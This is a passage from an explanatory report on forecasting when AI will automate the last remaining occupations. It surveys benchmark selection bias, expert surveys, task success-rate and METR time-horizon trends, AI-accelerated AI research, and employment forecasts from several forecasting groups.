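The time saved is much smaller. The writer can't tell in advance which drafts are bad, so they check all ten, at 15 minutes each, and then rewrite the two bad ones. This takes 4.5 hours instead of ten. If AI saves another 2.5 hours on the other five tasks, the writer saves eight hours out of 40, or 20%.

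A journalist could describe this job as 80%, 60% or 20% automated. By the standard of full automation, it is 0% automated, because the writer is still needed for all ten tasks.

Published figures on AI and work measure different things, so plotting them together would not show a trend. The 41.3% on the freelance index is a success rate, and the 4% in Anthropic's index is the share of occupations in which AI use has reached a certain breadth. The 57% that Yee and colleagues estimated for the United States is the share of working hours that technology could in principle take over.

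### Why gradable work comes first

Test designers need tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can judge in a reasonable time. Epoch AI compares this to searching under a streetlight, because benchmarks mostly track what is easy to measure. They rarely include work that is hard to specify or judge, which also seems most likely to need people for a long time.

The freelance index shows how this happens. Its developers began with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They ruled out 21 of them, including:

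- work with a physical part, such as local photography
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results
- work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as programming the server side of a website

After further checks, the final set covered 23 categories. The freelancers who had completed the projects supplied the briefs, so someone had already found out what the client wanted, and each brief was clear enough for at least one person to finish the job.

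Upwork's own benchmark has a similar limit because it includes only jobs that freelancers had completed and clients had accepted. It uses 322 of these jobs, each with 5 to 20 criteria. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes them as the work most favourable to automation. The benchmark excludes, for example, any job that collapsed because the client kept changing the request.

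Some samples leave out occupations on purpose. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks, covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, but not government or real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that people tracking the best models should test them where they will have the most impact, since many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2. This approach suits comparisons of expensive models, but forecasting when the last occupations will be automated requires nearly the opposite sample, one that includes work nobody has yet found worth automating.

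Selection can also make AI look less capable. The freelance index contains a lot of animation, design and audio work because evaluators had to see or hear the results, and AI was weak at this work in 2025. The index also excludes some kinds of programming that AI was already good at. The 2.5% in the first round therefore probably understated how much remote work AI could do at the time. But the index does not cover physical work or work with clients or teams, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do them. Robot tests do cover physical work, but mostly as short, separate tasks.

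Even for computer work, the tests leave out much of what a job involves. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick notes that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs.

The bias can grow over time, because developers can train AI more easily on work that they can grade. Epoch AI gives writing as an example of work where progress may be slow, partly because it is hard to measure whether an article has improved. Code is much easier to check. As AI takes over the gradable tasks, more and more of the work left for people will be tasks that the tests leave out.

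Suppose that half of all working hours go to tasks that are easy to grade, and that benchmarks test only those tasks. AI can do 90% of the gradable work but only 20% of the rest, so benchmarks show 10% of the work remaining when the true figure is 45%. A year later, AI can do 99% of the gradable work and 25% of the rest. The remainder on the benchmarks has fallen from 10% to 1%, while the true remainder has fallen only from 45% to 38%.

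Some of the remaining work may be hard to identify in advance. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions. Ho expects that once AI writes better questions than they do, the difficult part will be following the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A test of question-writing would not measure that skill. A forecaster who predicts when AI will master today's list of tasks may therefore predict too early a date for automating the whole job.

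## Extending measured progress to the remaining occupations

To turn measured progress into a date for full automation, a forecaster has to choose a measure, assume how fast it will keep rising, and decide what value would mean that no human work is left. Researchers have used estimates of how far each field of AI has come, success rates on sample tasks, and the length of tasks AI can complete. Any of these trends is easy to extend, but it is hard to show that the trend applies to the work AI is worst at.

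### How far each field has come

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson suggested asking AI researchers about past progress instead of asking them for forecasts. Someone who has watched a field for twenty years may know how much of the distance to human ability it has covered in that time, even if they have no idea when it will get there. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that research on probability had covered 5 to 10% of that distance, and he had noticed no acceleration.

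If a field covers a fraction $f$ of the distance in $d$ years and keeps the same pace, the number of years it still needs is

$$d\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right).$$

At a constant rate, a field that covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years has 180 years to go, and one that covers 5% has 380. By 2017 Hanson had informally asked about 15 experts how much of that distance their fields had covered. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists answers from less than 0.5%, for explanations that people can understand, to past human level, for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions). AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median projection from these answers at 372 years after 2020.

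ESPAI includes a similar question about the area in which each respondent has worked longest. The 2016 answers imply a median of 36 years from 2020. Grace and colleagues report a more recent median of 19 years. That is close to the 24 years that 2023 respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI, but far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years' experience in their field, which explains part of the gap between his result and ESPAI's. In the 2016 ESPAI, answers from respondents with less than ten years' experience implied a median of 24 more years. Answers from those with at least twenty years' experience implied a median of 142, but there were only eight such respondents.

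Accelerating progress would produce this pattern. Suppose a field has covered 20% of the distance in twenty years, with 15 of those 20 percentage points coming in the last five. A researcher who was there throughout would project another 80 years. One who arrived five years ago has seen the field cover 15 of the remaining 95 points, and would project about 27. Which projection is better depends on whether the recent pace continues or was a lucky spell. In 2023, 60% of ESPAI respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% said the first half.

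The newcomers now look closer to right, at least for language. One expert told Hanson in 2013 that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years. At that rate it would get there around 2093, but language models matched people on most of the field's standard tests within about a decade. For robotic grasping, another expert's answer of less than 1% implies almost 2,000 more years. That isn't a credible date, but the expert was right that grasping was much further behind.

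AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests several reasons why such projections can differ from direct forecasts. For example, researchers may know of reasons to expect progress to accelerate, or may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce human-level AI without the others.

The method's main problem for forecasting full automation is that it uses the median subfield. When that subfield reaches human level, about half of the others are still below it, but full automation requires even the slowest field that any job depends on to reach human level. The question also defines human level by the tasks that researchers in the area study, which may be much narrower than a job. The 19 years are therefore a projection for typical AI research topics, and their closeness to the HLMI date is not a good reason to think that 93 years is too long for the last occupation.

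### Success rates on thousands of tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured success directly on a very broad sample of work. Their group, MIT FutureTech, built the test in four steps:

1. GPT-4 screened O*NET's tasks and kept those where it judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
2. GPT-5 wrote short examples of these tasks, each containing all the necessary information and requiring only a written answer.
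3. A total of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words.
4. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers each, from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them.

The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. A manager could use an answer that scores 7 or higher without edits, though a 7 ("minimally sufficient") meets only the minimum requirements.

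| Lowest score that counts | Quality of the answer | Success rate, all models | Projected success rate by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

The headline projection of 88–97% uses the lowest of these standards. A score of 9 comes closest to the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, though it leaves out cost.

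To project the success rates, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly near 0% and 100% and fastest in the middle:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \delta R + \beta \log_{10} T)}}.$$

Here $R$ is the model's release date and $T$ is how long the task takes a person. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much harder longer tasks are, and $\delta$ measures how fast new models improve. Across all the models, $\beta$ is about −0.27, so making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. This flat slope is the "rising tide" of the title. In a "crashing wave", models would quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length.

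For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study's figures imply that the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, grow by about 45% a year. If that continues, the minimally sufficient success rate for these tasks develops as follows:

| Success rate | Approximate date |
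|---|---|
| 60% | Mid-2024 |
| 90% | Early 2029 |
| 99% | Mid-2035 |
| 99.9% | Late 2041 |

Near the top of the curve, each tenfold reduction in failures takes about six years. Full automation can tolerate some failures, since people make mistakes too. But its date depends heavily on how reliable the best workers are, and at these high success rates the projection relies entirely on the shape of the curve. Mertens and colleagues found similar results with one other type of curve, which supports the projections for 2030 more than those for the 2040s.

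They call their projections an upper bound because growth in computing power may become too expensive and algorithms may improve more slowly. However, their newest model dates from August 2025, and several measures suggest that progress has since accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures, with a trend two to three times as steep for models that reason before answering. Success rates could therefore rise faster than the upper bound.

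### How much work the projection covers

A success rate applies only to the kind of work in the test. Suppose a test covers tasks that fill 40% of all working hours, and AI succeeds at 95% of them. If the failures take up a proportionate share of the time, the result supports at most

$$0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.38,$$

or 38% of working hours. It says nothing about the other 60%. The true share that machines could do might be 38%, if they can do none of the untested work, or 98%, if they can do all of it. Raising the success rate from 95% to 100% would add only two percentage points. A forecaster would learn much more from a rough test of the other 60%.

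GPT-4's screening left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, or 62.6%. If models succeeded at 97% of these, those successes would cover only 61% of all tasks. The real figure would be lower, because a task needed only a 10% time saving to stay in the sample, and many of the tasks are only partly text. The examples also leave out opening files, using software and talking to someone repeatedly. Mertens and colleagues say they do not claim that all human work could soon be automated.

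Without this information, success rates by type of job can be misleading. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest rate, at 69.0%, followed by construction at 68.4%. Legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. But the test covers an electrician's written fault report and not the rewiring, whereas text makes up a much larger part of a lawyer's job, so these rates don't mean that AI is closer to replacing electricians than lawyers.

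### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not how long the AI runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it would succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

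According to *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (released in 2019) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in 2025). GPT-5 later reached about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks hard enough for the best models.

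Other details of the method also matter more for tasks this long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That would shift a projected date by only a month or two. It is also uncertain whether the latest models have a horizon of 20 hours or 100, and that difference would shift the date by much more.

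METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article puts the time horizon's doubling time at four months, compared with METR's own figure of 196 days, or about six and a half months, for 2019 to 2025.

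If either trend continues, task length would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, after seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would happen by late 2028 at the faster pace or by early 2030 at the slower one. Another five or six doublings would reach the length of a forty-year career.

Such a model could still leave many occupations unautomated. METR gives three reasons why even an AI with an eight-hour horizon could not necessarily do every job. The human times used to measure horizons come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than experienced staff. Horizons differ greatly between types of work. And most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer cannot score.

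A model may still fail at half of the tasks of a given length even if it can try them many times. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and failed on every attempt at another third. A forecaster interested in the last occupations to be automated would want to know what the tasks it always failed have in common, which can't be learned from the time horizon.

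### Why the two studies differ on task length

Success falls much faster with task length in METR's data than in the MIT study. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original results, they found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own. The difference grows quickly for long tasks:

| Length of task | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
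| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

(The 60% starting point is the same in both columns only to make the slopes easy to compare.)

Mertens and colleagues concluded that neither very short tasks nor errors in the reported durations could explain most of the difference. They think the type of work probably matters more. A program with one serious bug may fail completely, whereas a long written plan with one weak paragraph may still be usable. The MIT study also set a 700-word limit, however long the task would take a person, so it may have left out part of what makes long projects hard.

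The slope also affects the doubling time. A very short doubling time can mean that AI is improving quickly or just that task length makes little difference to success rates. In the MIT study, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. With METR's slope, the same yearly improvement in success rates would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

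### Does progress on easy work predict the rest?

If AI improves at the same rate on hard work as on easy work, the remaining occupations may not stay unautomated for long. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, but has found similar exponential trends outside software. If the horizon for one kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for another, it is ten doublings behind. The delay would be about three years if horizons double every four months, or a little over five years if they double every 196 days. People can therefore accept that AI is currently very bad at some of the last occupations and still expect them to be automated soon after the rest.

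The calculation underestimates the time needed if AI improves more slowly at harder work. With a doubling time of two years, the same ten doublings would take twenty years. For some work, such as calming a frightened patient, there may be no trend to extend because nobody has measured a time horizon for it.

In METR's 2025 data, AI did worse on "messier" tasks, which resemble real work more closely, than on less messy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. For a forecast, the rate of improvement matters more than the low starting point. However, even the messier tasks were mostly computer work that METR could score automatically, so they are weak evidence about managing a school or repairing a roof.

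Newer results suggest that models still lag on work that can't be easily checked. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have no quick way to score hard-to-grade work, such as choosing a research direction, and train a model on the result. This is a good reason to expect progress to be faster on easily checked work, but two tasks are too few to establish how much the rates differ or how long the difference will last.

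In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson examined whether the features that make a job likely to be automated had changed. They compared 251 job features from O*NET with 1,505 expert reports of how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The best 25 features explained about 55% of the variation in automation, while pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation explained about 15%.

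The best predictors of how automated a job was fitted traditional kinds of automation and did not change over the twenty years, but jobs gained features that made them easier to automate. Scholl and Hanson found no evidence yet of an automation revolution. If this pattern had continued, the jobs least like factory or routine office work would have been a good guess for the last to be automated.

The study's data end before modern language models, which are especially useful for writing and programming. A pattern that held for twenty years could have changed in the next five. Repeating the study with O*NET's newer ratings would test this. If the same features still predicted automation, that would suggest AI's abilities have not yet had much effect on which jobs firms automate.

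### How earlier task forecasts turned out

Forecasters can also compare experts' past predictions about specific tasks with what AI has done since. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do this by 2023. The respondents did not expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, until about 2050. In late 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90.

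The forecast for one physical task, folding laundry, was too early. Respondents expected a robot to do it as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but the robots of that year were much slower than people. These three examples are too few to measure the survey's accuracy, but they show that its forecasts can be either too early or too late. It would therefore be a mistake to move every date earlier because AI became good at mathematics.

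The experts' revisions were also uneven. Of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved 21 of 32 tasks earlier and 11 later. The average date moved one year earlier, and because the surveys were more than a year apart, the average expected wait fell by over two years.

Over the same period, the forecast FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Expectations about individual tasks and about the last occupation do not change in proportion. If essays or mathematics contests become automatable ten years earlier than expected, forecasters cannot reliably infer how far the FAOL date will shift.

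### If AI speeds up AI research

All of these projections would be too late if AI research itself became much faster. In the most direct evidence so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thought AI's help was much of the reason. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that the estimate is for "well specified tasks".

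The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

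OpenAI's results show how uneven AI's contribution still is. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The overall completion rate was 23% in March, according to OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026), so it doubled in about seven months.

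Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity:

1. Better models come from more computing power as well as better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Software research also needs both people and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, or about four to nine times.
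3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which roughly fits Cotra's number. Both numbers are uncertain, since Cotra's depends on simple assumptions and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. But if the staff's estimate is right, AI already does much of the work that its own improvement depends on, and further acceleration is plausible.

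The forecast for the last occupations depends heavily on how much of the remaining development work AI can speed up. Suppose automating the last occupation would take 20 years at the old pace. If all of that work is AI research, AI could speed up all of it. If 12 years are research and the next eight are spent testing machines and collecting data in the physical world, AI could shorten only the first 12.

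| Pace of AI research | Years needed if everything speeds up | Years needed if only research speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 20 | 20 |
| Twice the old pace | 10 | 14 |
| Twice the old pace at first, doubling every year | 3 | 10 |

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warns that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress will probably not keep up with the company's measures of coding and experiments. The two assessments are compatible because METR's covers only the next year and only work inside an AI company, where researchers can test most ideas on a computer.

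Automating trades such as roofing and plumbing may require more physical testing, which is slow, but AI research could reduce the amount needed if it led to robots that could learn a task from only a few demonstrations. Faster research on well-specified tasks would then bring forward the automation of the last occupations, even if current benchmarks include no tasks like theirs.

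## What current forecasts assume about the remaining jobs

Few forecasts current in late 2026 address the last occupation to be automated. Some give a date only for the automation of cognitive work. Others predict how many people will have jobs in a given year, which depends on adoption and demand as well as on what machines can do. Even an accurate forecast of either kind can give little information about when full automation will become feasible.

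### Dates for cognitive work

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how well-known forecasters have changed their minds since 2023. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-assisted forecasting, includes only people and groups who have published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. They include Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario.

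Despite the "all" in the title, the shared endpoint is when machines can do "most" purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. This excludes cleaning, nursing care and roofing. The tracker's author concedes that even this definition fits some of the researchers only loosely.

The chart plots median dates between 2026 and 2046. Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, which FutureSearch links to rapid progress at Anthropic. These revisions are evidence of how forecasters read progress in software and research, and a forecaster could make any of them without changing their view of when a robot will be able to rewire an old house.

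The Forecasting Research Institute asks a larger group. Its expert panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and it also surveys superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

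- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Both conditions are looser than those for full automation. They could be met even if people still did a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every office occupation and the AI cost $200 an hour where a person costs $40.

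The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Combining the medians gives an overall chance of only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, or 40%, by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so around 2057. (This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

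The panel's short-term forecasts look too cautious. The median expert expected that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete with 80% success would be 3.4 hours long, on METR's measure. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

### Employment in particular occupations

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can submit probabilities and receive a score for accuracy. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of how US employment will differ from its 2025 level, overall and in selected occupations. The occupational forecasts will be checked against official employment statistics. The published forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent answers. Five professional forecasters with strong records also have to explain their reasoning.

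On 5 December 2026, Metaculus showed these median changes since 2025, with a dash where it lists no forecast for 2027:

| Occupation | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Registered nurses | +3.5% | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Engineers | – | +3.7% | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% |
| Construction workers | – | +2.5% | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% |
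| School teachers | – | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | – | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| Labourers and movers | – | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| Financial specialists | −0.4% | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Software developers | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |

(The hub's main page shows a somewhat larger overall fall of 4% by 2035.)

Forecasters expect nine in ten jobs to remain even for software developers. The ranges are wide, though, and forecasters see a one-in-four chance that developer employment will fall by more than 31.8%. Total hours worked could also fall more than employment, because the median forecast for the average working week in 2035 is 36.5 hours, compared with about 38 now. Together, the shorter week and the fall in employment would reduce total hours by about 6%.

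The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow by about 3% over the next decade. Metaculus treats this projection as a baseline with little or no effect from AI, and its forecasters expect growth about five percentage points lower. On a separate question, they expect employment in 2035 to be 0.7% above its 2025 level if AI benchmark results stagnate, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. About three of the five points therefore seem to depend on further AI progress. The other two could come from wider use of existing AI, or from different views about population and demand. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the question about stagnation.

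Some professional forecasters expect a slow decline partly because of limits on what machines can do. One expects many jobs, including some that people think are easy to automate, to have a "surprisingly large long tail of tasks" that AI will take a while to learn. Another gives the O-ring argument that a job survives as long as part of it needs a person, but expects AI to improve so much by 2035 that this will no longer protect enough jobs.

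Slow adoption can also keep people in an occupation after machines become able to do the work. Metaculus quotes the forecaster Patrick Molgaard on photographic process workers, whose numbers took from 2010 to 2015 to halve even though digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. At that pace, an occupation takes almost 17 years to lose 90% of its workers. If machines became able to do a job in 2030, official statistics could still show thousands of people doing it in the mid-2040s.

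Forecasters depart from the exposure scores in two cases. Teachers score high on exposure, but forecasters expect only a mild decline because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers score low because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to start displacing them by 2035. The warehouse forecast is more relevant to full automation because it concerns what machines will be able to do.

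Forecasters now expect smaller job losses in the most vulnerable occupations than they did at the hub's launch, even though AI has kept improving. At launch, they expected the most vulnerable group of occupations to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least vulnerable to grow by 4.6%. The hub now defines these groups as the three occupations with the lowest forecasts and the three with the highest, and the December medians for them are −9.6% and +6.9%. New forecasters joining may explain part of the change.

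### Participation in 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) looked further ahead in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (about 3%) completed it, and 69 economists remained in the final sample.

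Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; washing dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
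| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; assisting in any home or factory | 14.0% |

A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The rapid scenario is therefore close to full automation, and it includes robots, unlike the definitions that cover only cognitive work. But it covers only "most" tasks, so the occupations that take longest to automate could still be left to people.

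If the rapid scenario comes true, economists expect US labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of this decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to other causes such as ageing. So they expect most adults to be working or looking for work twenty years after machines surpass people at most tasks. The share of adults with jobs would be lower than 55%, because participation includes the unemployed.

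An economist could make this forecast for two reasons. They may think that the remaining tasks, together with new ones, will be enough to employ most people. Or they may expect regulation and habit to keep people in jobs that machines could do, a possibility survey respondents were told to consider. Only the first belief implies that some occupations will remain unautomated for a long time under the feasibility definition, but a forecast of the participation rate doesn't show which belief the economist holds.

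Karger and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts for 2050 differ mainly because experts disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how fast it will arrive. For example, under the same rapid scenario, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expects 5.3%. This 1.8-point gap is larger than the one point that the rapid scenario adds to the economists' forecast.

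### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate what different assumptions about AI would do to the US economy by 2030. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. Their model is useful here because it separates what AI could do from what employers use it for. The share of work done with AI is

$$m \times d,$$

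where $m$ is the share of work within AI's reach and $d$ is the share of that work for which people actually use it.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4% of workers. AI can affect only these. The other 37.6%, such as builders, cleaners and drivers, keep all their tasks in every scenario. The assumptions for 2030 divide up work as follows:

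| Share of all work in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Within AI's reach but done without it | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| In cognitive occupations, beyond AI's reach | 42.4% | 32.4% | 12.4% |
| In other occupations | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 48% of cognitive work (30 divided by 62.4), in nine cases out of ten without a person. Annual growth reaches 15.4%, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 21.5%, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Wages in the other occupations are a third higher than they would have been without AI, because their workers have become relatively scarce.

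That wage increase depends entirely on robots not improving. If machines also learned to build and clean, these occupations could no longer absorb displaced office workers. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics, so their model cannot be used to forecast the automation of the last physical occupations.

The division into two groups also describes some jobs poorly. The technical paper counts healthcare practitioners, a group that includes registered nurses in the official classification, as cognitive workers. In the model, AI can eventually take over all the work of cognitive occupations. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the same model, gives bathing a patient as an example of something AI can't do, and suggests nursing as a job displaced programmers could move into. A nurse's physical tasks should be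 part of the remainder, but the model counts them as work AI can eventually do.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expects AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and expects people to use it for 40% of the work it can do. In the model, these expectations produce an economy close to the substantial scenario. The conversion from tasks to work caps AI's expected capability at 95% of knowledge work, even for a respondent who expects it to do all eight tasks, including making a Nobel-level discovery.

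*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of a comparison between employed US adults and Anthropic staff, reports that the US adults expect AI to be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working time by 2030 on average, while the staff expect 75%. That would leave 72% of working time for the first group and 25% for the second. Sacher and colleagues found that people in both groups who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mostly about AI's abilities.

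This looks like the opposite of what Karger and colleagues found among experts, but the two surveys compared different things. Sacher and colleagues compared people at an AI company with the public over four years. Karger and colleagues studied forecasts for 2050 by people who had all considered the same scenarios. Forecasts for the next few years may depend mainly on how good AI will get, and forecasts for later decades on what people will still do once AI is very good.

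### How fast employers adopt what works

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability, which they expect to keep improving quickly.

Current usage partly supports them. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, and they set the starting value of $d$ at only 10% because firms that use AI do so for few of their tasks. According to Metaculus, 15% of US workers used AI daily in May 2026. Its median forecast is 52% by 2030 and 67% by 2035, which would still leave a third of workers not using AI every day.

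The case for a shorter lag is that slow firms may not survive. One of Metaculus's professional forecasters expects new companies built around AI to enter many industries and displace the old ones over several years. Suppose established firms would need 20 years to reorganise, but a much cheaper newcomer that employs few people starts with 1% of the market and doubles its share every year. After six years it has 64%. Few companies double their share for that long, but the example shows how the lag could be shorter than the time existing firms need to reorganise.

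Competition creates less pressure to automate in many of the occupations likely to remain. The law protects judges and pilots, state schools don't close when a rival adopts better software, and a tiny trade such as violin making may not attract new competitors. Competition could therefore speed up automation a great deal in accounting and customer service but have little effect on judging or violin making.

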